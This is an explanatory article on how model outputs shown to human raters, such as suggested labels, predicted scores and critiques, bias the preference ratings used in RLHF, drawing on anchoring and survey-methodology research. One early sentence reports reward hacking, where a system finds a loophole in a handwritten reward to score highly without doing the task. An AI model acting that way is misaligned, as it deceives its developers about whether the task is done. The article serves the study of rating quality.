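# How shown model outputs bias the human ratings used to train AI models

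## How human ratings train a model, and what raters are shown

Preference-based training uses people's judgments of an AI model's outputs to shape its behaviour. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, once those models can produce fluent text. The raters who judge the outputs include crowdworkers on data-labelling platforms, as well as doctors, lawyers and programmers whom developers hire for their expertise.

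While judging, raters often see other model-generated material, such as a suggested answer, a score, a critique, or a second response. Any such material is a displayed output. It can make the rating more accurate by pointing out something the rater missed, or less accurate by leading the rater to accept the model's mistake. In both cases, the rating is used to train a model.

### From a rating to a trained model

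In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so as to receive more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores an answer to a tenant's question about a lease. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when engineers write a formula for such a task anyway, the system can find a loophole that earns a high reward without doing the task. Learning the reward from people's judgments avoids the need for a handwritten formula. This idea took its present form in 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a system's goal from comparisons between behaviours, and it was later named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

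*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, or score a single response. Next, a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a number, is trained to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the original language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model, which can score far more responses than raters could read. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the ratings, but they depend on the ratings just as much.

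Raters usually report which response they prefer and how strongly. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, raters compare two responses on a six-step scale that runs from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", with a separate option for when neither is valid. Three to five people judge each pair independently, and NVIDIA keeps the three judgments that agree most closely.

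To turn choices into rewards, most open reward models use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, call the dominant choice in that field. Suppose the reward model gives response A the reward $r_A$ and response B the reward $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function, written $\sigma$, of the difference:

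$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater picks A is about 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Training starts from the raters' choices and finds the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 pick A, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would fit equally well. Because the formula places all responses on a single scale, it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the formula as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly circular.

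The formula has a term for each response but none for anything else on the screen. Suppose a note beside the two responses leads ten more of the hundred raters to choose A. The fitted difference rises from 1.0 to about 1.6, exactly as it would if A had been a better answer.

### The rater's screen

Displayed outputs come in six main kinds.

- A suggested label is a model's answer that the rater accepts or corrects; another name for it is a pre-annotation. In the experiments of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some raters saw a plain line under the passage reading "Suggested tags from AI:", while others saw the suggested label picked out in a coloured highlight.
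- A predicted score is a number, such as a model's estimate of a response's quality or its confidence in an answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built a screen that splits a task into parts and shows the model's confidence alongside pre-filled answers that the rater can edit.
- A draft is text for the rater to revise. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion dataset to HelpSteer3-Preference, one pool of people wrote feedback on a model's response and a separate pool then edited the response to match the feedback.
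- A critique points out faults in a response.
- Retrieved evidence is source material, for instance search results. The raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) skim a source document, read two responses side by side, highlight the passages they like and dislike, and only then choose.
- A competing response is the other answer in the pair. Nearly every preference task has one.

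An unaided rating is one a person gives without being shown a label, score, draft or critique, all of which contain an opinion. Model outputs can still influence an unaided rating, because a rater who compares responses sees a competing one.

Developers show raters this material partly to save time and money. Checking an answer takes less time than producing one, and *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, describes suggested labels as faster and cheaper than human labelling from scratch. Developers also show it because model outputs can be hard to judge. Models now write long reports and carry out tasks with many steps, and a rater with a few minutes may be unable to tell whether the result is right. On the safety-related questions that Shi and colleagues collected, three unaided raters voting together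 got 62.5% right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving raters model-written critiques for this reason, but warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might defer to it every time.

### What developers disclose

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI give the fullest public account of current practice. Before a rater sees a pair of responses, language models add notes that give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good response should contain, and a guideline written for that pair. Raters check and edit these notes. The protocol lets them consult search engines and leading chatbots, requires them to search on questions of fact, and forbids them to leave the decision entirely to a language model.

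For pairs that the models have marked as objective, a language model also checks each response in advance, in batches, and labels it correct or incorrect. The stated purpose is "to speed up annotation", and Liu and colleagues report a drastic gain in efficiency because raters no longer have to question a chatbot themselves. The rater still reads the response and is responsible for the final judgment, and the company counts the result as human annotation. In the terms above, the rater has a suggested label for each response, plus a model-written guideline for how to weigh them.

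Few accounts go into this much detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a short section on crowd workers. It lists their tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" and covers pay and workplace standards, but does not describe the rating screen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The index has indicators for the instructions that data workers receive and for their pay and conditions, but none for what else they are shown.

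In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) reviewed OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward and judged that they disclose too little about RLHF for a meaningful evaluation of deployed systems. Outsiders therefore do not know how often the largest developers show preference raters suggested labels or scores. The open datasets show that it happens but cannot be used to estimate how often.

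### A rating as a survey answer

A labelling screen looks a good deal like a web survey: a question, some material, a row of buttons. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, took the resemblance seriously and brought the findings of survey methodology, the study of how people answer questions, to the collection of training data. They are careful about where the comparison breaks down. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves and end when the questions run out, while a rater judges outside objects, one after another, often for as long as they choose to continue. But a question such as "which response is more helpful?" asks for an opinion, and opinion questions are where survey answers are most sensitive to their surroundings, because people often form the opinion on the spot. (Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) who repeated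 comparisons three days later favoured the same response only 68.0% of the time.)

D'Alonzo and colleagues apply the same view to preference collection. RLHF, like survey research, elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, but they find that it falls short of that field's standards, for example in how developers define the population whose preferences they claim to capture. They also compare it to content moderation, since the developer tells raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and the results determine what the model may say.

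Survey researchers describe answering a question as four steps, and a displayed output can affect each one. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant considerations, forms a judgment from them, and fits that judgment to the available options. People can go back a step or skip one. They also take shortcuts by settling for the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing.

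For example, a tenant asks an assistant whether their lease allows subletting. It does, with the landlord's written consent and sixty days' notice. Response A says that subletting is allowed with written consent but leaves out the notice period. Response B wrongly says that the lease forbids subletting, and adds that any change of occupant needs sixty days' notice. The rater sees the lease, both responses, the question "Which response is more helpful?" and a critique written by a model: "Response A leaves out the notice period. Response B is better."

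"Helpful" is vague, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A critique about an omission nudges the rater toward reading it as "complete" before they consider either answer. The rater then searches for considerations. They open the lease, look for the notice period, and stop when they find it, a page before the clause on subletting. At the judgment step, the rater has confirmed one fault in A and noticed none in B. The critique's verdict also gives them a starting point, from which people tend to adjust too little (an effect known as anchoring). Finally, when choosing which button to press, a rater who leans only slightly toward B may choose "better" rather than "slightly better" because "better" is already on the screen.

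The final rating does not show which of these happened, but the two need different remedies, since a clearer definition of "helpful" fixes only the first.

### Information and bias

A shift in a rating is a bias when it moves toward a wrong or irrelevant output, but not when useful information causes it. If the rater had read "Response B misreads clause 14" in the critique, checked the clause, agreed and switched to A, showing the critique would have served its purpose.

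The two can look identical to an observer. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter show a screen from an experiment in which raters copy carbon-emission figures from company tables. The table gives a value of 533, the AI suggests 523, and the rater must say whether the suggestion is correct. A rater who clicks "yes" out of trust makes an error, but if the suggestion had been 533, clicking "yes" out of trust would have been right. The lease example is harder because the first sentence of that critique is true. That sentence still draws the rater to the worse response by taking attention away from the subletting clause, so the shift counts as bias even though the rater learned a fact.

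Separating the information raters get from a model's output from the bias it introduces requires a gold label, a carefully established answer to check ratings against, and separate counts for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. Shi and colleagues did this with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7%. On questions that Sonnet, answering alone, got right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points, but on those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracted about 5.6. The comparison is observational, and other differences between the conditions may explain part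 of the gap, but the pattern is what we would expect if the candidate answers both informed and biased raters.

Such losses are examples of over-reliance, in which raters follow a wrong output and do worse than they would have unaided. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which raters don't use an output that was right. The matching terms for suggested labels in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) are undercorrection, which means leaving a wrong label in place, and overcorrection, which means changing a right one. A protocol that makes raters more suspicious can reduce undercorrection but increase overcorrection.

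Many preference tasks have no gold label, meaning no agreed correct answer. Two people can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being mistaken, so the test of what a rater was shown is whether it gave them a reason relevant to the question. A note that one poem borrows two lines from another poet gives such a reason. A predicted score with no explanation is harder to classify. It is evidence if the model that produced it has a good record on poems, but a rater who just follows it contributes nothing, and the dataset then records the model's prediction as a human judgment.

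Raters' overall accuracy can rise even when seeing a model's answers makes them less accurate on the questions the model gets wrong. In Shi and colleagues' other condition, raters saw a screen of subtasks with pre-filled answers from Google's Gemini, and overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. On the questions Gemini got wrong, where a second opinion matters most, the raters were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% unaided.

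## Why a displayed answer moves a judgment

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment that used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. People watched it stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Although the number on the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the question, it acted as an anchor, a value that people see before making a judgment and that tends to pull the judgment toward it.

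A rater who sees "predicted score: 9" beside a chatbot's response is in a similar position, except that a model's score usually carries some information about the response. How much that difference matters depends on why anchors work, which psychologists still disagree about.

### Four explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this as a loop in which people test whether the current value is plausible, move away from it if it isn't, and test again. Suppose a rater would find any score from 5 to 7 plausible for a response. They would stop at 7 if shown a 9, and at 5 if shown a 3. If anchoring works this way, people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor.

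Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four studies with 898 people and found no effect of time in any. In one of the less convincing studies, people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, some of them under a two-minute limit, but most of those under the limit got through only 12 to 17 rivers, so they spent about as long on each as everyone else. In a better test, 368 people saw another participant's "example answer" for five seconds before answering questions such as the height of the tallest redwood. A time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but the example answer influenced people with and without the limit about equally.

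Röseler and colleagues would drop the idea that people move steadily away from the anchor, though they think a model in which people adjust back and forth might still hold. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests another revision, in which people stop adjusting because a bigger move would feel extreme. The adjustment account may not apply to displayed outputs at all. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich found that people adjust from anchors they come up with themselves and know to be wrong, such as 0°C for the freezing point of vodka, but not from uncertain anchors that someone else supplies. A model's score is clearly the second kind, though later researchers dropped the distinction.

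A second explanation is selective recall. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that comparing something with an anchor brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor. A rater deciding whether a response deserves a 9 would look for reasons why it might, and those reasons would still be in mind when they chose their own score. The anchor should then matter only if the evidence it brings up bears on the judgment and would not have come to mind anyway. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported support for the second condition. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and found no sign of the mechanism, although anchoring itself was robust. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated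 with the anchor value* tested recall directly by asking people for an example of the category they had just compared with an anchor, and found that the anchor did not bring matching examples to mind.

A third possibility, called the scale distortion theory, is that the anchor changes how large the numbers seem but not what people believe about the object. After a displayed 9, a 7 may seem a modest score, so a rater who thinks a response is fairly good gives it a 7 instead of a 6. The theory implies that the effect is brief, because the next number on the same scale should change how large the numbers seem again.

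In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) tested 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, a simulated slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, the anchor, and people said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller than that number. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons. An anchor of 1,000 raised the estimate for its own object by about 234 metres compared with an anchor of 1, despite the twelve other questions in between. The anchor for the previous object had no clear effect. If ratings behave the same way, a displayed score will influence the rating of its own response even when the rater scores hundreds of responses on the same scale and sees many other displayed scores.

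Finally, people may infer that a value is relevant because someone chose to show it to them. Unlike the other three explanations, this one could make the shift reasonable, at least when the model has a good record. If it is right, the effect should shrink when people know the number is random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Schley and Weingarten, did find weaker effects for random numbers. But this inference cannot be the whole explanation, because Bahník's participants watched the slot machine spin and its numbers still influenced them.

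No single explanation fits all of these results, which makes it hard to design a rating screen because each explanation implies a different remedy. If raters adjust too little from the displayed answer, giving them more time should help. If their recall is selective, searching for contrary evidence should help. If they infer that a score is informative, telling them how often the model is wrong should help.

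### What replicates and what does not

Anchoring is among the most robust effects in psychology. Schley and Weingarten gathered 2,601 measured effects and found an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With an effect of that size, about four-fifths of the people who see a high anchor give a higher answer than the average person who sees a low one. However, the effect differs a lot from study to study, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The effect was weaker or absent when people saw a number without comparing anything to it, and when the anchor measured something other than the quantity they were estimating. Incentives also reduced it.

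Experience does not remove the effect. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study of trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. The judges gave sentences almost eight months longer after considering a demand for 34 months than after considering a lower one. The demand came from a computer science student rather than a prosecutor, so deference to legal expertise can't explain the shift.

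Several well-known extensions of the anchoring effect have replicated poorly. Bahník notes that studies in which just having a number in mind sways people's judgments tend not to replicate. Röseler and colleagues cite a failure to replicate an experiment that flashed numbers too quickly for people to notice. A famous experiment found that random numbers changed what people would pay for ordinary goods. Collins recounts in *Replicating anchoring effects* that when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated it, they found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

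The evidence is also weak on who is susceptible to anchoring and when. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich reported that how far people adjusted changed with warnings, distracting tasks and how much a person enjoys hard thinking. One attempt to repeat this failed and another had mixed results. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues could not measure individual susceptibility reliably, even with more than 50,000 anchored estimates. A labelling company that used a short quiz to screen out easily anchored raters would therefore be selecting raters mostly by chance.

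For preference data, the most important finding is that the anchoring effect depended on how people gave their answers. In Röseler and colleagues' studies, it was strong when people typed a number, inconsistent when they marked a visual scale, and absent when they chose between two alternatives. The two-alternative study had only 60 participants, who judged whether a grid held more b's or d's, so it can't settle the question. Still, nearly all the classic evidence comes from typed numbers, whereas most preference raters choose between two responses. That evidence applies well to a rater who types a score after seeing a predicted one, but other mechanisms may matter more for a rater who picks A or B after reading that a model prefers B.

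### Saving effort and trusting the machine

One of these is satisficing, or taking shortcuts when answering questions. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which survey respondents did not read all the options on a list, and other studies in which people took more shortcuts as a survey went on. Some respondents learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no". Many labelling screens instead encourage "yes", because "yes, the suggestion is correct" finishes the item while "no" opens a box to fill in. Survey researchers also recognise acquiescence, a tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions regardless of their content.

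Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated decisions. It depends on what people believe about the machine. According to research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop*, the bias grows when a system has performed well, and people rely on a system more if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. But people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans overall.

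Anchoring, satisficing and automation bias can all produce the same average rating, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by the average alone. Suppose raters would give an essay 60 out of 100 unaided, and the average rises to 65 when the screen shows a predicted score of 80. Under anchoring, most raters move to somewhere near 65. Under satisficing, three-quarters stay at 60 and a quarter copy the 80, probably after barely reading the essay.

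Trust in the model could produce either pattern, but its effect should change with the source line. If the 80 is attributed to a trainee, raters who were deferring to the AI should move less, while those who were saving effort should still copy it. If everyone has to type a score, even to accept the 80, copying no longer saves effort, so the effort-savers should move back toward 60. A shift that survives both changes is most likely anchoring. On a yes/no screen, reversing the question from "Is this label correct?" to "Is this label wrong?" also tests whether raters agree by default, since those who do will now reject a label they would have accepted.

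The separation between anchoring and trust is not perfect. If anchoring works partly because people infer that a displayed value is relevant, it will also weaken when the source looks less credible, which makes the two hard to tell apart even in principle.

### What happened when survey agencies showed people an answer

Survey agencies were asking people to check existing answers long before anyone asked raters to check an AI's suggestions. In dependent interviewing, a respondent to a repeated survey sees or hears their previous answer and confirms or changes it, as in "Last year you were working as a bookkeeper. Is that still right?" Eckman and colleagues report that respondents tend to say the old answer still applies, so real changes and old mistakes both go unreported.

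Agencies still use the method because asking afresh also causes serious errors. People describe the same job in different words, and coders put the same description in different categories. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, recounts an early check on the Swedish labour force survey, in which only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real and the rest were coding errors. With finer categories, only 30% were real. For a survey meant to measure change, recording so many false moves is worse than missing some real ones.

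Preference raters have a similar problem, since they often reverse their own choices within days. Showing them their earlier choice would make them more consistent, but that consistency wouldn't be evidence of accuracy. *A questionnaire design for dependent interviewing* points out that running this procedure on a web page adds a risk, because no interviewer is there to catch errors.

Dependent verification is even closer to reviewing an AI's label. Census offices turn written answers such as "I fix lorries" into numerical codes for occupation or industry. In dependent verification, a second coder sees the code the first coder assigned and either keeps or changes it. In independent verification, the second coder works without seeing the first code, and a computer compares the two codes.

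In 1967 Statistics Sweden examined how well the dependent method had worked in its 1965 census. Three skilled coders independently recoded a sample, and their majority answer served as the standard. For a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy item, verification had reduced the errors in 1,147 cases from 19 to 9, or by 53%. For industry, a hard item with a three-digit code, it had reduced the errors in 548 cases from 80 to 53, or by only 34%. Lyberg thinks this standard makes the verifiers look somewhat worse than they were, because it counts a code as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders chose it.

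Other agencies found much the same. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which verifiers missed at least half of the coding errors. In a related task, field workers who walked an area to correct a list of addresses added only 81% of the missing homes.

Harris (1984) reported in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that dependent verifiers at the US National Center for Health Statistics, who could see the codes they were checking, accepted up to 70% of wrong codes in some cases but almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. These mistakes made batches look more accurate than they were, and the agency decided whether to accept each batch from the errors that verifiers found in a sample. Under one of its plans, a batch with a 14% error rate had a 5% chance of passing if the verifier caught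 every error and a 71% chance if the verifier missed half of them.

Both agencies moved most of their difficult coding to independent verification. The US agency's studies had found that dependent checks worked better on items that need little judgment, such as age and place of birth. Dependent checks are also quick and cheap, and Statistics Sweden did not use independent verification for its whole 1970 census because of the cost. Independent coders can also make the same mistake. Harris notes that when all three coders of a medical record agreed, the code was right 98.5% of the time, but when only two agreed, it was right just under 80% of the time. In 1982 his agency began using two independent coders, with a third only when they disagreed. This change and smaller samples cut the staff time for checking its medical coding by 75%.

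Lyberg concluded that the best coders should do the initial coding and weaker coders should verify it. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 20% of cases and another in 10%, and any verifier catches half the errors. Usually the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies, which leaves an error rate of 10%. Swapping their jobs reduces it to 5%. Managers disliked the idea. The argument assumes that skilled verifiers are no better at catching errors than unskilled ones, which the Swedish evaluations roughly supported. If the same is true of people reviewing AI suggestions, improving the model that makes the suggestions will improve the final labels more than hiring better reviewers.

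### Four principles of dependent verification

Lyberg and colleagues used four principles from social psychology to explain why verifiers miss so many errors, and *Bias in the Loop* restates these principles for people who review AI suggestions.

1. People save effort. Accepting a code that looks all right takes less work than deriving it again, and less still if a change requires a justification.
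2. People use heuristics, or rules of thumb. After three correct codes in a row, a verifier may decide that the coder is reliable and stop looking closely.
3. Liking or trusting a source can override reasoning about what it produced. For AI suggestions, this means that a reviewer's general attitude to AI could affect which errors they notice.
4. People expect a system to be logical. An odd code then looks like the result of a rule the verifier doesn't know, when it may only be a slip.

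The first principle is close to satisficing, and the third to automation bias. The fourth resembles the assumption that a value is on the screen for a reason. It seems especially likely to apply to language models, where reviewers usually can't inspect the reasons for a label. *Bias in the Loop* tested predictions from the first three principles on 2,784 people. It didn't test the fourth, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong label may be assuming there is a reason for it or may not be checking it.

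### When assimilation turns into contrast

All the shifts described so far are cases of assimilation, in which a judgment moves toward the surrounding material. Sometimes a judgment moves away from that material instead, which is called contrast. For example, people look shorter when they are near someone very tall.

In 1992 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed that information can move a judgment in either direction, depending on how people sort it. Their judgment moves toward the information (assimilation) if they include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, and away from it (contrast) if they set it apart as a standard of comparison. In their experiment, people who had been thinking about a politician caught up in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but rated other individual politicians as more trustworthy. The disgraced politician lowered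 their opinion of the group because he belongs to it, but other individuals looked honest compared with him. Strack and Mussweiler found a similar boundary for anchors, whose effect reversed when the comparison and the estimate concerned sufficiently different things and the information that came to mind for one was not representative of the other.

On this account, a predicted score, a suggested label or a critique will usually produce assimilation because it is about the response being judged. A competing response should produce contrast because it is a separate object, so a mediocre answer will look better beside a bad one. The wording of the question can change the effect. After reading a bad response, a rater should be more generous than usual if asked to score the next response, but harsher if asked to score the assistant as a whole.

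## How the size of the shift is measured

Survey researchers test whether the form of a question changes the answers by randomly assigning people to different versions of it and comparing the results, a method called a split-ballot experiment. Fowler (2004), in *More on the Value of Split Ballots*, reports one that compared two almost equivalent questions. In one group, 71% of people said they had ever had at least 12 alcoholic drinks in a year, while only 53% of the other group said they had ever averaged more than one drink a month. In another experiment, adding examples of strenuous housework to the question raised the average number of days on which people reported doing any from 2.7 to 4.7 a month. But adding examples of dental specialists to a question did not change the number of dental visits people reported. Fowler doubts that even a skilled question designer could have predicted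 both results.

The same design works for displayed outputs. One group of raters judges the items unaided, and one or more other groups judge the same items with the output on the screen. Because raters are assigned to groups at random, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the display. Detecting smaller shifts requires larger groups. Fowler's drinking experiment had fewer than 80 people in each group, which was enough to detect a gap of 18 percentage points, but detecting a gap of 5 points with the same confidence would take about 1,000 people per group.

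Experimenters can also randomise by item, so that each rater sees the model's output on some items but not others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising across cases and notes that this is feasible even where the law requires a human to make the final decision. This design cancels out differences between strict and lenient raters, but seeing the output on some items can affect how raters judge the rest. For example, a rater who has learned from fifty displayed scores that the model rates long answers highly may start marking up long answers even when no score appears.

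### Why acceptance rates mislead

A company that shows raters suggested labels already records how often raters accept them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that acceptance doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who agreed with it anyway. If 80% of raters accept the suggested label "polite" for a message, and 75% would have chosen it without the suggestion, the suggestion changed the result by only 5 percentage points.

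Comparing accepted suggestions with rejected ones doesn't measure the shift, because raters choose which suggestions to accept. They mostly accept the ones they already agreed with, so their ratings would be close to the accepted suggestions even if seeing them had no influence.

How often people accept an AI's advice is also a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that is right on 7 out of 10 yes/no decisions and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person gets all ten decisions right if the three rejected recommendations are the wrong ones, but only four right if all three were correct. Someone who accepts 70% at random can expect to get 58% right, compared with 70% for accepting everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore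 distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

Human ratings can rise and fall with a model's real scores even if raters never see those scores, because people and a reasonably good model both give high scores to good responses. To measure how much seeing a score shifts ratings, an experimenter has to randomise the displayed value, for instance by showing some raters a 6 and others a 2 for the same response. The displayed number then has no connection to the response's quality, so if ratings still follow it, the display is the cause.

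### The anchoring index

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, by Jacowitz and Kahneman, describes a procedure for measuring the shift in numerical estimates. A calibration group first answers the questions without seeing an anchor. The experimenters then use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for new participants. This makes the anchors about equally extreme on every question, so the experimenters can pool results from questions with very different answers.

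The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}$$

Suppose unaided raters give a response an average of 4.0 on a 7-point scale. Raters who see a predicted score of 6 give it 4.8 on average, and those who see a 2 give it 3.2. The index is (4.8 − 3.2) / (6 − 2), or 0.4. An index of 0 would mean the displayed score had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean the ratings differed by as much as the displayed scores did.

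The formula does not use the unaided average, but an experimenter needs it to tell whether both anchors had an effect. In this example, each score pulled the rating 0.4 of the way from 4.0 toward itself. If the averages had been 5.4 and 3.8, the index would still be 0.4, but the high score would have pulled the rating 0.7 of the way and the low score only 0.1. A model that scores most responses generously would then inflate the ratings far more than one would expect from the index.

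The index also works when raters choose between two responses. A choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, so the two possible displays, "the model prefers A" and "the model prefers B", are one unit apart. If 60% of raters choose A after seeing the first display and 45% do after seeing the second, the index is 0.15.

### Weight of advice

The anchoring index compares groups. To measure how far one person moves, experimenters ask for a rating, show the model's answer, and ask again. The weight of advice, as *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) defines it, is

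$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final rating} - \text{initial rating}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial rating}}$$

A rater who starts at 4, sees the model's score of 6 and moves to 5 has a weight of 0.5. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the starting point matters because two raters can finish equally close to the model's score for different reasons. If the model's score is 7 and both raters end at 6, the weight is 0.8 for the one who started at 2 and zero for the one who started at 6.

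A positive weight is not necessarily a bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that moving halfway toward the advice is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. They cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average, so by this standard people usually give advice too little weight.

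The ratio is unreliable when the initial rating is close to the advice, and undefined when the two are equal, because the formula divides by zero. If they are one point apart on a 7-point scale, the weight can only be a whole number, and a rater who changes their score by two points gets a weight of 2 or −2. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. They used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. A rater who starts at 4, sees a 6 and drops to 2 gets a weight of 1/3, the same as someone who moves a third of the way toward the advice.

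A better solution is to fit one weight to all the ratings together, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does. Each rating then counts in proportion to the square of its distance from the advice, so a rating four points away counts sixteen times as much as a rating one point away.

A harder problem is that people change their ratings even when nobody advises them. A rater who would give a response 4 on most days might happen to give it a 2. If the model's score is 6 and the rater returns to 4 on a second look, the formula gives a weight of 0.5, although the score had no influence. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The gap makes it harder for people to remember and repeat their first answer, but it also leaves time for their judgments to drift.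 A group that rated twice without advice would show how much of the change is drift.

Asking for a first rating may also change the second one. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can anchor on their own initial answer, and that in many real workflows nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's. Yet 20 of the 22 studies of reliance on AI that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked for an initial answer. Most raters who review suggested labels see the suggestion from the start, so a split-ballot experiment is closer to their situation.

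### Separating help from harm

None of these measures shows whether a shift made the ratings better. To find out, experimenters can split the items by whether the AI was right, as Shi and colleagues did. In an invented example, the AI's suggestion is right on 750 of 1,000 yes/no questions.

| Questions | Correct unaided | Correct with suggestion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (750) | 540 (72%) | 600 (80%) | +60 |
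| AI wrong (250) | 150 (60%) | 90 (36%) | −60 |
| All (1,000) | 690 (69%) | 690 (69%) | 0 |

Judged by overall accuracy, the suggestions did nothing. In fact they corrected 60 answers, on balance, and spoiled 60 others. Overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If $p$ is the share of items it gets right, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

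which here is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 24 = 0 points. Now replace the AI with one that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that raters respond to its right and wrong suggestions just as before. Overall accuracy rises by 4.8 points, even though a wrong suggestion does exactly as much damage as it did before.

*Bias in the Loop* gives formulas for the rates of overcorrection and undercorrection:

$$\text{overcorrection} = \frac{\text{right suggestions marked wrong}}{\text{right suggestions shown}}$$

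$$\text{undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong suggestions marked right}}{\text{wrong suggestions shown}}$$

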